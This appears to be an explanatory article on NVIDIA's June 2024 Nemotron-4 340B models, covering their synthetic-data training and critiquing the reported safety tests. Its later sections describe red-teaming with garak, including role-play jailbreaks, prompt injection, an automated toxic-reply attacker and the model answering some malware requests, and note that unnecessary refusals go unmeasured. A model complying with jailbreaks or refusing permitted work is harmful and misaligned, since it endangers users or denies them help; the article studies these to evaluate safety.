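# NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B: the open release of June 2024 and its reported safety evaluation

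## The three models and how their training data was generated

Nemotron-4 340B is a family of three large language models that the American chip maker NVIDIA released in June 2024. A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. All three models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the network responds, and run the models. The licence permits commercial use of the models and their outputs.

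Nemotron-4-340B-Base is a base model, which continues a given text. NVIDIA trained it further on requests and replies to produce Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, an instruct model that answers users in conversation. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is a reward model, which scores the assistant's replies in a conversation instead of writing text. Developers can use the scores to choose between two replies or discard poor ones.

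The main purpose of the family is to produce synthetic data, which is training text written by a model instead of by people. Human examples are slow and expensive to collect, and several providers of commercial models forbid customers to train competing models on their output. In its release announcement, NVIDIA described a pipeline in which the instruct model writes candidate training text and the reward model grades it. The company had made the instruct model in much the same way. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports that over 98% of the data used for alignment, the training that turns a base model into an instruct model, was synthetic. NVIDIA's announcement lists safe outputs among the aims of such training, but the training does not guarantee that a model is safe.

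The 2024 models are a different generation from the almost identically named "Nemotron 4" family, which NVIDIA announced on 1 December 2026. The newer family has a new architecture, and its first model, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027.

### Scale

The base model has about 341 billion parameters: 9.4 billion in its embeddings (the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back) and 331.6 billion elsewhere. NVIDIA trained it on 9 trillion tokens, of which 70% were English text, 15% text in other languages and 15% computer code. NVIDIA began training on 1,536 H100 processors and increased the number twice, reaching 6,144, which it used for 7.6 trillion of the tokens. At the published rate of 8 seconds per step, with 2,304 sequences of 4,096 tokens in each step, training on those 7.6 trillion tokens would have taken about 75 days. For the last trillion tokens, NVIDIA gave more weight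 to high-quality sources and added a small number of question-and-answer examples.

The model can handle at most 4,096 tokens at once, a limit called its context length. That is roughly 3,000 English words for prompt and reply together, which limits the synthetic data to fairly short texts. The model is also expensive to run. NVIDIA chose its size so that it would fit on one server with eight H100 GPUs at 8 bits per parameter. At 16 bits, it needs two such servers, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct* model card.

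### The human examples and the reward model

People annotated only about 20,000 examples for the whole alignment process. NVIDIA used half for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The other half is HelpSteer2, a public dataset that NVIDIA used to train the reward model and for preference fine-tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better.

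*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users posted their conversations; the team discarded ChatGPT's replies for licensing reasons. NVIDIA's own models wrote most of the new responses and human writers supplied 5.9%, so people contributed mostly by judging text. At least three annotators, from a pool of about 1,000 in the United States hired through Scale AI, rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Agreement was poor at first, at 0.465 for helpfulness on a scale where 1 is perfect, but rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable annotators. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

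To make the reward model, NVIDIA took the base model and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs five numbers, one per attribute. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* model card recommends combining them into a single score as follows:

$$R = 0.3\,\text{helpfulness} + 0.74\,\text{correctness} + 0.46\,\text{coherence} + 0.47\,\text{complexity} - 0.33\,\text{verbosity}$$

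A response with full marks on the first three attributes and a 2 on each of the others scores 6.28. Taking one point off correctness lowers the score to 5.54, while taking one point off helpfulness lowers it only to 5.98. But the weights are a poor guide to what the annotators cared about, because helpfulness and correctness are very strongly correlated in HelpSteer2 (0.943).

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward averaged 92.0% accuracy across four categories of RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test cases in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. This was the top result in June 2024, but by October a smaller NVIDIA model had reached 94.1%, according to its model card, *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*. Wang and colleagues chose the weights for the test by searching for the best set, which may slightly inflate the 92.0% figure.

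### Writing the prompts

To create synthetic data, NVIDIA first generated prompts with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Mixtral generated broad topics and then subtopics for each, which came to 3,000 topics with some collected by hand. It then generated questions about each topic. These tended to be very short, so NVIDIA used a second instruction to have Mixtral revise them with more context or detail. NVIDIA produced writing tasks the same way, but added a type of document, such as an essay or a newsletter, to the topic. For questions about a given text, Mixtral received a web document and generated tasks based on it. Mathematics and programming prompts were based on lists of 17,000 mathematics keywords and 12,000 Python keywords.

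NVIDIA gave some of these prompts requirements that a program can check, such as a reply in exactly three paragraphs. It also built two-turn prompts, which contain a question, an answer and a follow-up question, because preference data usually covers only single exchanges.

NVIDIA also used real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. To compare them with the synthetic prompts, it had Mixtral answer both kinds and scored the answers with the reward model. Answers to the synthetic prompts scored as more helpful on average, and NVIDIA concluded that the real prompts were harder. Using synthetic prompts alone would therefore have meant training the model on easier questions than people actually ask.

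### Dialogues and preference pairs

For supervised fine-tuning, NVIDIA generated three-turn dialogues by having a model alternate between answering as the assistant and writing follow-ups as the user. NVIDIA instructed the model to play an ordinary user, one who asks complex questions, or one who is brief and critical. It removed polite filler from the user turns because models imitating users tend to thank the assistant more than real users do. The reward model then scored each dialogue, and NVIDIA dropped those below an undisclosed threshold. Mixtral generated the first batch of dialogues, and each improved instruct model generated the next.

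Each preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. NVIDIA used several intermediate models to answer each prompt, which produced responses of varying quality. For harder pairs, it sampled the best of those models several times. The method for choosing the better response depended on the prompt. NVIDIA chose the correct response when the prompt had a correct answer, as with school mathematics problems, and used a program to check the responses when the instruction could be verified that way.

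Most prompts have no such answer. For these, NVIDIA first had a language model compare the two responses twice, swapping their order the second time, and kept a pair only if the verdict stayed the same. It later used its reward model to score each response separately, because the reward model did better on RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, which pairs a good response with a slightly better one. The reward model's accuracy on that category was 0.87 and the language-model judge's was 0.54, where chance would give 0.50. NVIDIA does not name the judge, which performed poorly for a language model. In a comparison Wang and colleagues published the same month, a version of GPT-4 scored 0.74 to 0.75 on the same category. The results justify NVIDIA's switch but are weak evidence against language-model judges in general.

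### Checking the 98% figure

NVIDIA gives the sizes of four training sets: 800,000 examples for code SFT, 200,000 for general SFT, 160,000 for the first preference method and 300,000 for the second. These total 1.46 million. With 20,000 human-annotated examples, the synthetic share is 98.6%, in line with the claim. The two preference sets may overlap, but even if the larger contains all of the smaller, the share falls to 98.5%.

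Without the code examples, the synthetic share falls to 97%, and in the general SFT set, where the 10,000 human examples presumably went, it is about 95%. Some examples counted as synthetic also include text written by people. Many prompts came from real users, and the mathematics problems came from existing datasets. NVIDIA also mixed in some human-annotated question-answering data but did not report how much. The reward model that filtered the dialogues and ranked most of the pairs was trained on HelpSteer2, so the judgements of those 1,000 annotators influenced far more of the data than a count of examples suggests.

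### The training stages

NVIDIA split supervised fine-tuning into two stages because it had found that training on all tasks at once made them interfere with one another, especially coding. The model first trained for one pass on the 800,000 code examples. These came from Genetic Instruct, a method that starts with a few good problems, has a model mutate them into new ones, and keeps those that a language model judges correct. The model then trained for three passes on the 200,000 general examples, with a little code mixed in to prevent forgetting.

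Next came Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used form of preference fine-tuning. It compares the model in training, $\pi$, with a frozen earlier copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_l$, the quantity of interest is how far the model has moved towards the chosen one:

$$h = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

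Here $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly training holds the model near the frozen copy. DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(h)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. This loss keeps shrinking as $h$ grows, so DPO keeps raising the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, however close in quality the two were. NVIDIA observed two side effects. The probabilities of both responses fell, even when the chosen one was good, and gains on one benchmark usually came with losses on another. As a partial remedy, NVIDIA added a small SFT term that rewards the model for reproducing the chosen response.

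Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), NVIDIA's own method, gives the push a stopping point. It takes the difference between the two reward-model scores,

$$g = \eta\,\bigl(r^*(x,y_c) - r^*(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

with $\eta = 1$ in NVIDIA's runs, and trains $h$ to match it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \sigma(g)\log\frac{\sigma(g)}{\sigma(h)} + \bigl(1-\sigma(g)\bigr)\log\frac{1-\sigma(g)}{1-\sigma(h)}$$

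The loss is zero when $h = g$ and positive everywhere else. If the chosen response scores only 0.2 higher than the rejected one, the target is $\sigma(0.2)$, or about 0.55, and the model learns only a slight preference. With a gap of 2, the target is about 0.88. If $\beta = 1$, the top of the range NVIDIA tried, the model reaches the first target by raising the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by a factor of about 1.2, and the second by a factor of about 7.4. Beyond the target, the RPO loss rises again, which pushes the model back. DPO treats both pairs alike, and its loss keeps falling as the odds increase. Errors in the size of the reward gap therefore affect RPO but not DPO, which depends only on which response won.

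NVIDIA ran RPO three times, starting each round from the model the previous one produced, and published scores for every stage. In the table, MT-Bench is a conversation test that GPT-4 scores out of 10. The other rows are percentages: MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and IFEval tests whether the model follows checkable instructions (here the strict score per prompt).

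| | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | RPO 1 | RPO 2 | RPO 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

NVIDIA writes that RPO improved all metrics uniformly. All of them did improve between DPO and the final round of RPO, but some fell between rounds. HumanEval fell from 70.7 to 68.3 in the second round before rising to 73.2, and MT-Bench fell from 8.31 to 8.22 in the third. Both drops are small, and HumanEval's amounts to four of its 164 problems.

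The IFEval score rose from 61.7 to 79.9, the largest gain after SFT, and nearly all of the increase came from the first RPO round. NVIDIA took the templates for its checkable training instructions from the paper that introduced IFEval, so the model was trained on the kinds of instruction that the benchmark tests. It is unclear how much of the 18-point gain would carry over to other kinds.

### Where safety entered the training

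NVIDIA states one rule for handling unsafe requests. It divided the LMSYS prompts into two sets without overlap, one for SFT and one for preference fine-tuning. It removed prompts flagged as potentially unsafe from the SFT set to avoid eliciting undesired dialogue. It kept such prompts in the preference set so that the model could learn to distinguish safe from unsafe responses. NVIDIA does not say how many prompts were flagged.

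How the model would learn this has to be inferred. A request for help with a crime has no correct answer to check responses against, so either the language-model judge or the reward model must have ranked them. The judge's instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but do not mention harm. None of the reward model's five attributes is harmlessness. A preference for refusing could only have come indirectly, from annotators who marked harmful answers down as unhelpful or incorrect.

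There is some evidence that they did. The annotation guidelines that Wang and colleagues published include a sixth rating, a pass or fail for safety, which the reward model does not predict. One sample response in the guidelines tells a person with eczema that the illness may be a sign of a tainted soul. It fails on safety and also gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness. However, the guidelines define helpfulness as how far a response gives the user what they requested, and on a literal reading a refusal deserves a 0. The list of prompts to skip included those with personal data, those that needed coding skills and a few other kinds, but not unsafe requests. Annotators were to flag unsafe content, but Wang and colleagues do not explain whether flagged material stayed in the dataset.

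The resulting reward model scored 91.5% on RewardBench's Safety category, which tests whether a model prefers a refusal when the request is unsafe. Wang and colleagues had not expected this, since HelpSteer2 does not focus on safety, and they suggest that annotators may implicitly associate helpful responses with safe ones. But training on ratings of the same five attributes does not always produce this preference. They also trained Llama 3 70B base models on HelpSteer2 and on its predecessor, HelpSteer, which uses the same attributes. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 92.8% on Safety, while the one trained on HelpSteer scored 56.8%, not far above chance.

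With an accuracy of 91.5%, the reward model ranked about one test pair in twelve the wrong way round. NVIDIA does not report its accuracy on the flagged LMSYS prompts, but if it was the same there, a similar share of those pairs would have trained the instruct model to prefer the unsafe answer. NVIDIA also filtered the pairs for quality before DPO. Where no ground truth existed, it kept only pairs whose chosen response had a high score, which may have removed some pairs in which a terse refusal beat a harmful answer but scored below the threshold. The filter before RPO was looser.

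Without the flagged prompts in the SFT set, the model probably saw few demonstrations of how to decline a dangerous request, unless the 10,000 human-annotated SFT examples included some. NVIDIA does not describe the content of those examples. The only set of refusals it describes is for tasks a language model cannot do, such as ordering a pizza or opening a web page.

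## The test for harmful content with Aegis

NVIDIA tested the safety of Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct with Aegis, with the vulnerability scanner garak, and with red teaming, in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Only the Aegis test compared the model with another. Aegis is NVIDIA's own system for detecting harmful content. It consists of a labelled dataset, a list of hazard categories, and classifiers, which are models that mark text as safe or unsafe.

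### The labelled dataset

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues built the dataset at NVIDIA and describe the process in *AEGIS* (2024). They took prompts from a public collection that Anthropic had gathered to train harmless assistants, and had a model from Mistral write new responses. Each example is a prompt alone, a single exchange or a longer conversation. The dataset had reached 26,541 examples by April 2024.

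Twelve annotators in the United States labelled the examples, with at least three people on each. They agreed about 74% of the time, and the team gives no figure corrected for chance. This disagreement limits how accurate any classifier can be when judged against these labels.

The annotators labelled each dialogue as a whole, not the prompt and response separately. A dialogue in which a user asks how to send a bomb by post and the assistant refuses could therefore count as unsafe. This matters for the Nemotron test because the classifier had to judge responses.

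### The hazard categories

NVIDIA mentions 12 categories in one part of its technical report and 13 in another, and defines 12 in a table. The thirteenth is presumably "Needs Caution", which is used for ambiguous text and is listed thirteenth in the instructions for the Aegis classifiers.

The test portion of the dataset has 1,199 examples: 639 unsafe, 412 safe and 148 labelled "Needs Caution". Ghosh and colleagues do not break down the unsafe examples by category, so the last column below contains estimates that assume the same mix as in the full dataset. The estimate for "Needs Caution" is 159, close to the actual 148.

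| Category | Main content | Labels in the dataset | Estimated number in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal planning and confessions | Help with crimes, admissions of crimes | 2,979 | 137 |
| Hate | Prejudice against protected groups, slurs | 2,016 | 92 |
| Violence | Physical harm to people, animals or property | 1,768 | 81 |
| Harassment | Bullying, humiliation, discrimination | 1,241 | 57 |
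| Sexual | Explicit content, sexual services | 1,204 | 55 |
| Privacy | Personal information that is not public | 1,041 | 48 |
| Regulated substances | Illegal drugs, alcohol, tobacco, cannabis | 817 | 37 |
| Profanity | Swearing and obscene language | 526 | 24 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | Illegal acquisition, making or use | 516 | 24 |
| Suicide and self-harm | Encouragement, methods, stated intent | 190 | 9 |
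| Threat | Stated intent to harm, intimidation | 91 | 4 |
| Sexual (minor) | Sexual content involving children | 66 | 3 |

Another label, "Other", covers hazards outside the list. The team used annotators' notes on these to identify nine rarer categories, including fraud, malware and political misinformation. Only 132 examples in the full dataset are labelled "Other", so the test provides very little evidence about such hazards.

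Some of the rules are strict. The instructions for the Llama Guard classifiers prohibit both discussing the arguments for and against owning firearms and helping people consume alcohol. A balanced essay on gun control or advice on choosing a wine could therefore count as unsafe.

### The classifiers

The team started from Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that Meta had built from its Llama 2 model. They trained two versions of it on 11,000 Aegis examples using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The "defensive" version treats "Needs Caution" as unsafe, while the "permissive" version treats it as safe. NVIDIA does not specify which version judged Nemotron-4's responses.

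Ghosh and colleagues evaluated the classifiers mainly by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe examples that the classifier flags). A perfect score is 1. On the Aegis test examples, the defensive classifier scored 0.85, the permissive one 0.76 and the original Llama Guard 0.62.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the test examples are unsafe and F1 does not count correctly classified safe ones. A classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.79 if "Needs Caution" counts as unsafe and 0.70 if it counts as safe. If the defensive classifier's precision and recall were both 0.85, it would miss 15% of the unsafe examples and wrongly flag 29% of the safe ones.

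Other results are more favourable. Both classifiers are good at ranking unsafe text above safe text, scoring 0.941 on a measure that covers every possible threshold for flagging. That is only slightly above the original Llama Guard's 0.930. The defensive classifier flagged all 100 plainly dangerous prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, while the permissive one flagged 98 and the original flagged 87. Scores were much lower on ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, at 0.64 for the defensive classifier and 0.68 for the permissive one. None of these tests measured how well the classifiers judge a response separately from its prompt.

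### The comparison with Llama 3

NVIDIA gave the Aegis test prompts to Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct and to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Meta had released two months earlier. It used an Aegis classifier to assess each response and plotted the unsafe response rate by category. This rate is the share of all responses that the classifier marked unsafe.

The text of the technical report contains no figures for these rates. NVIDIA describes Nemotron's rate of unsafe responses as very low, and as negligible for violence, suicide and self-harm, sexual content involving minors, privacy, harassment, threats and "Needs Caution". Some unsafe responses concerned criminal planning and regulated substances, and NVIDIA planned to address these in later updates. The text does not mention hate, sexual content, weapons or profanity. NVIDIA concludes that the two models are comparable in safety.

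Some of the rates are uninformative because NVIDIA calculated each category's rate as a share of all responses, including responses to harmless prompts and to prompts from other categories. If the test had contained three prompts about the sexual abuse of children and Nemotron had given a harmful answer to all three, the rate for that category would have been only 0.25%. The same problem affects the rates for threats and, to a lesser degree, suicide. The rates for violence, harassment and privacy are more informative, since each category probably had around 50 prompts or more. Criminal planning was the largest unsafe category, which may partly explain why failures showed up there.

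The overall rate has the same weakness. About a third of the test examples are labeled "safe", and a model is unlikely to respond harmfully to those. If 2% of all responses were unsafe and all of them were replies to unsafe prompts, the failure rate on unsafe prompts would be 3.8%.

### How errors by the classifier affect the result

In a footnote, NVIDIA acknowledges that the classifier can wrongly flag safe responses and miss unsafe ones. It left human labels, which would show how often this happens, to future work. Without them, the true rate of unsafe responses is unknown. If $p$ is the true rate, $s$ the share of unsafe responses that the classifier catches and $f$ the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, then the reported rate is

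$$r = ps + (1-p)f$$

In a hypothetical example, 2% of a model's responses are unsafe, and the classifier catches 85% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones. Correct flags then make up 1.7% of all responses and false alarms 2.9%, so the reported unsafe rate is about 4.6%. This is more than double the true rate, and nearly two thirds of the flagged responses are harmless.

Now suppose a second model gives half as many harmful answers, for a true rate of 1%. Its reported rate is 3.8%, only 0.8 points lower. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, because with 1,199 prompts per model the 95% margin of error is about 1.6 points if the two sets of results are independent. The test would probably fail to distinguish the two models.

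Errors can also create a difference where none exists. If both models have a true rate of 2%, but the classifier wrongly flags 3% of one model's safe responses and 1% of the other's, the reported rates are 4.6% and 2.7%. This could happen if only one of the models tends to repeat the user's request when it refuses.

If the classifier flagged only 1% of responses, it cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of the safe ones, but it may have missed many harmful responses. For example, if 2% of responses were harmful and the classifier caught half of them with no false alarms, the reported rate would be 1%. The main uncertainty about NVIDIA's result is therefore how many harmful responses the classifier missed.

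Labelling whole dialogues adds to the doubt. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a newer classifier trained with dialogue labels and with separate labels for responses. When judging responses on two outside tests, the classifier had F1 scores of 0.753 and 0.789 with separate labels, but only 0.511 and 0.521 with dialogue labels. The effect on the original Aegis classifiers may have been smaller, because Meta had already trained Llama Guard to judge both prompts and responses. The original classifiers also cannot have flagged most refusals of unsafe requests, since more than half of the test examples are unsafe and NVIDIA reports that very few responses were flagged.

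Even a perfect classifier of harmful content would not detect unnecessary refusals. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so it normally counts as safe, whether or not the request deserved an answer. A model that refused all 1,199 prompts, including the 412 safe ones, would have an unsafe response rate of zero. Under the Aegis rules, a response to someone who expresses a wish to die should include information about health resources, but a bare refusal would probably count as safe there too. The Aegis team describes excessive caution as a big problem in safety systems. NVIDIA does not report how often either model refused, and models with similar unsafe response rates could differ greatly in usefulness.

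### Later versions of Aegis

The second dataset, published in January 2025, addresses several of these weaknesses. It contains 34,248 examples, about half standalone prompts and half prompts with a response. Besides Anthropic's collection, Ghosh and colleagues used three sources, including one of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The Mistral model that wrote most of the responses had complied with many harmful requests, so the team used Google's Gemma 2 to write 5,200 refusals. They also added fraud, malware and misinformation to the taxonomy instead of leaving them under "Other".

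People still labelled whole dialogues. If they judged a dialogue safe, its response counted as safe. If they judged it unsafe, three language models voted on whether the response itself was harmful. Accuracy on this dataset's responses therefore partly measures agreement with other models, and it does not replace the human check that NVIDIA had planned for Nemotron-4's responses.

NVIDIA now calls this dataset Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2 and has released a series of classifiers that share its categories. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-content-safety* model card (2025) describes one that labels prompts and responses separately. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* describes a successor that supports nine languages and 23 categories. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes another that was trained on a larger model's reasoning and can apply safety rules that its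 users write.

Two classifiers from 2026 also accept images. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* card describes the first, and Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) describe the second in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*. The table compares their F1 scores on the second Aegis dataset with those of the classifier the Aegis team trained in 2025.

| Classifier | Published | Parameters | F1 on prompts | F1 on responses |
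|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 AegisGuard | January 2025 | 8 billion | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Nemotron 3 Content Safety | March 2026 | 4 billion | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator | August 2026 | 4 billion | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Scores on this test have not risen since early 2025, although the newer classifiers are half the size and handle more kinds of input. Qwen3Guard, a competing text-only classifier from China, scores about the same, with 0.87 on prompts and 0.86 on responses. Disagreement among the annotators may partly explain the lack of improvement, since the 2025 paper again reports their agreement as about 74%.

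The newer classifiers still make enough errors to distort a low unsafe response rate. Nemotron 3 Content Safety is 84% accurate on Aegis responses, so it gets about one in six wrong. In NVIDIA's tests on three sets of harmless questions about images and documents, it wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 5.8% of the inputs. For Nemotron 3.5, Singh and colleagues report an average of 3.0% on the same three sets, which matches the false-alarm rate in the invented example above. These false-alarm rates are for prompts with images, and the rate for text responses may differ.

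Aegis is still used to test language models. NVIDIA's *safety_eval* documentation lists the second version among the tests in its evaluation software, along with a variant that also checks the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

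## The garak vulnerability scan and what was left untested

NVIDIA also scanned Nemotron-4 340B for security weaknesses with garak, an open-source program that sends a language model many test prompts and checks the replies for known problems. More than 70% of the scan's attempted jailbreaks succeeded, which was the worst published result of the safety evaluation.

### How garak works

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare garak to a network scanner, which sends data to the computers on a network and analyses what comes back. A garak probe is a set of prompts aimed at one kind of weakness, such as repeating text memorised in training or completing an ethnic slur. Garak sends each prompt to the model, ten times in one published example, because the replies can differ. A detector then judges every reply. Users can also have garak vary the prompts, for instance by paraphrasing or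 encoding them. At the end, garak writes a log of all prompts and replies, a list of the failures, and a summary that ranks the probes by failure rate.

In a sample run, garak prints the number of attempts that ended "ok" and the model's failure rate for each probe. NVIDIA reports a "pass rate", which is presumably the share that ended "ok". A model that withstood 56 of 200 attempts would then have a pass rate of 28% and a failure rate of 72%.

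Some detectors are classifiers, while others search for keywords. One family of jailbreaks tells the model to play a character without rules, and its detector looks for phrases that show the model has accepted the role. The detector counts a reply with such a phrase as a failure even if nothing harmful follows, and it can pass a harmful reply that lacks one. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that keyword detectors catch only problems that are already known. They add that measuring a detector's accuracy may require people to label replies from each model. NVIDIA reports no such check for Nemotron-4.

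Most probes send fixed prompts, but one uses a small language model to lead the target towards toxic replies over several turns. The garak team trained this attacker on conversations from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had provoked toxic replies. The attacker drew toxic replies from all seven models tested, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an older open-weight model. The team calls the Anthropic data somewhat stale because many developers have already used it to train their models against harmful output. Aegis also took its prompts from Anthropic's public safety data, so the two tools overlap.

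The team warns against treating garak results as a benchmark. Users configure each run differently, and a failure that matters in one application may not matter in another. In 2024 the probes were only in English, and no set of probes can cover every vulnerability.

### What the scan found

NVIDIA scanned the model in ten categories at several stages of development. The categories include jailbreaks, toxic text, code generation, leaks of users' conversations, recovery of training data, and prompt injection, in which text given to the model overrides its instructions. NVIDIA sums up the results as "nominal to good performance", without defining either term, and then describes three weaknesses.

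The only figure given is for jailbreaks, where the pass rate, the share of attempts the model resisted, was below 30%. If the rate was 28% and every attempt had the same chance, someone trying one jailbreak after another would have needed 1.4 attempts on average to succeed. This would not take much skill, since NVIDIA tested existing jailbreaks, and garak's collection includes 666 that people had shared in online communities.

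NVIDIA's explanation is that training a model to be helpful tends to make it easier to jailbreak. It could have checked this for Nemotron-4 by comparing scans from before and after preference fine-tuning, but it published no such comparison. The training data may also have contributed, since the supervised fine-tuning set probably contained few refusals of dangerous requests.

The second weakness was that the model answered some requests for malware, both complete programs and parts of them, though it refused others. NVIDIA did not check whether the code worked, so the scan does not establish that the model could write working malware. In some cases, the model may not even have complied with the request. In an example from Derczynski and colleagues, the malware detector is named "AnyCode", which suggests that any code in the reply counts as a failure.

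NVIDIA also asked leading questions about prime numbers, logic, and facts with several conditions, and the model had a low success rate. It gave plain yes-or-no answers to logic problems that have no solution, and it denied that some prime numbers are prime. The garak paper shows GPT-3.5 making the same kind of mistake when it denied that 7,253 is prime and offered 19 and 383 as factors, although their product is 7,277. The prime-number probe is a narrow test because it only tries to make the model deny a true prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would pass. Still, these errors matter for a model whose main purpose is to write training data, since wrong answers that get through the quality filter would end up in other models.

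NVIDIA leaves out most of what a reader would need to interpret the scan. It does not give the version of garak, the probes it ran, the number of attempts, or scores for the other nine categories. It did not publish a scan of any other model, so readers cannot tell whether a jailbreak pass rate below 30% was unusual in June 2024. It is also unclear which version of the model each finding describes. NVIDIA attributes the malware answers and the low success rate on leading questions to "Nemotron-4 340B Chat", but the released model is called Instruct, and one of the intermediate models had "Chat" in its name.

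The scan's bad results are more informative than its good ones. *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, a later NVIDIA article on the company's methods, explains that developers can train a model to resist the prompts in a public test, so a perfect score does not show that the model is secure, although a low score does reveal weaknesses. By this reasoning, the jailbreak result is good evidence of a problem, whatever the exact rate, but "good performance" in other categories is only weak evidence of safety.

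### What NVIDIA told users

In its release announcement, NVIDIA wrote that the instruct model had "performed well across a wide range of risk indicators". The announcement did not mention jailbreaks or malware, but it advised users to check that the model's outputs were safe and accurate. It referred readers to the model card for details of the safety evaluation.

The model card lists Aegis, garak and human red teaming but gives no results for any of them. A developer who followed the announcement's advice would not have learned that most jailbreaks succeeded. That finding is in the technical report, on the last page before the conclusion.

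In the model card, NVIDIA answers "None" for measures against unwanted bias and for the participation of groups that the model could harm, but also warns that the model may amplify social biases from its training data. NVIDIA also answers "None" to whether the model can generate personally identifiable information. Two garak categories test whether an attacker can recover or recognise training data, but readers cannot check that answer without the scores.

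### Human red teaming

NVIDIA devotes one line to the third method, human red teaming. It does not report how many people took part, which topics they covered or what they found.

*Defining LLM Red Teaming* describes a more demanding process, in which human red teaming is a critical part of release decisions and NVIDIA postpones a release if a model falls short of expectations. Red teamers try to discover what a model can be made to do, and a single failure is enough to show that it is possible. NVIDIA could therefore reasonably not publish a failure rate for Nemotron-4, but it could have described the failures. The article also says that red-teaming results go into the company's model cards, but the Nemotron-4 card, which NVIDIA updated in May 2025, contains no such results.

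A separate human evaluation does not cover what the garak scan left untested. Annotators rated responses to 136 prompts for helpfulness and truthfulness, and NVIDIA compared the ratings with those for a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Nemotron won 28.2% of the comparisons, tied 46.6% and lost 25.2%. These percentages fit 408 judgements, or three per prompt, which would mean 115 wins and 103 losses. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The only adversarial prompts were in a miscellaneous category of four prompts, which also included reasoning problems.

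### Missing tests

NVIDIA describes no dedicated test of dangerous biological, cyber or autonomous capabilities. The Aegis weapons category includes biological and chemical weapons, and garak covers malware, but both tools test whether a model complies with a request. A capability test would measure whether the model's help lets people do something dangerous that they could not do without it. The two kinds of test can give different results, because a model may comply with a request for a weapon but give useless instructions, or give real help through a series of questions that each look harmless.

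Anyone who downloads the released weights can train the model further and may be able to remove its tendency to refuse, but NVIDIA reports no test of how easily this can be done. It also gives no separate safety results for the base model, which it released without alignment.

NVIDIA also relied heavily on its own tools. Its staff built Aegis and led the work on garak, and Shaona Ghosh and Leon Derczynski, who led the papers on these tools, are among the contributors to Nemotron-4. This gave the company a lot of control over what to test and report, although it did publish the poor jailbreak result. Outsiders can repeat the scan because garak and the model are both public. The main obstacle is the cost of running such a large model.

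### Training compute

The amount of computation used in training is a rough indicator of how capable a model might be. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Nemotron-4-340B-Base this gives

$$6 \times 341\ \text{billion} \times 9\ \text{trillion} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{operations}$$

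NVIDIA's hardware figures support the estimate. NVIDIA trained the model on 7.6 trillion of the tokens by running 6,144 processors for about 75 days, at 41% of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second each. That comes to about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and the formula gives nearly the same figure for that number of tokens.

The total is above $10^{25}$ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The Act was not yet in force when NVIDIA released the model, but a training run of this size was a good reason to test for dangerous capabilities directly. Crossing the threshold does not show that Nemotron-4 was dangerous, because compute is an imperfect guide to ability. On the HumanEval programming test, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct scored 73.2%, while Qwen-2-72B-Instruct, a Chinese model with about a fifth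 as many parameters, scored 86.0%.

### NVIDIA's later risk framework

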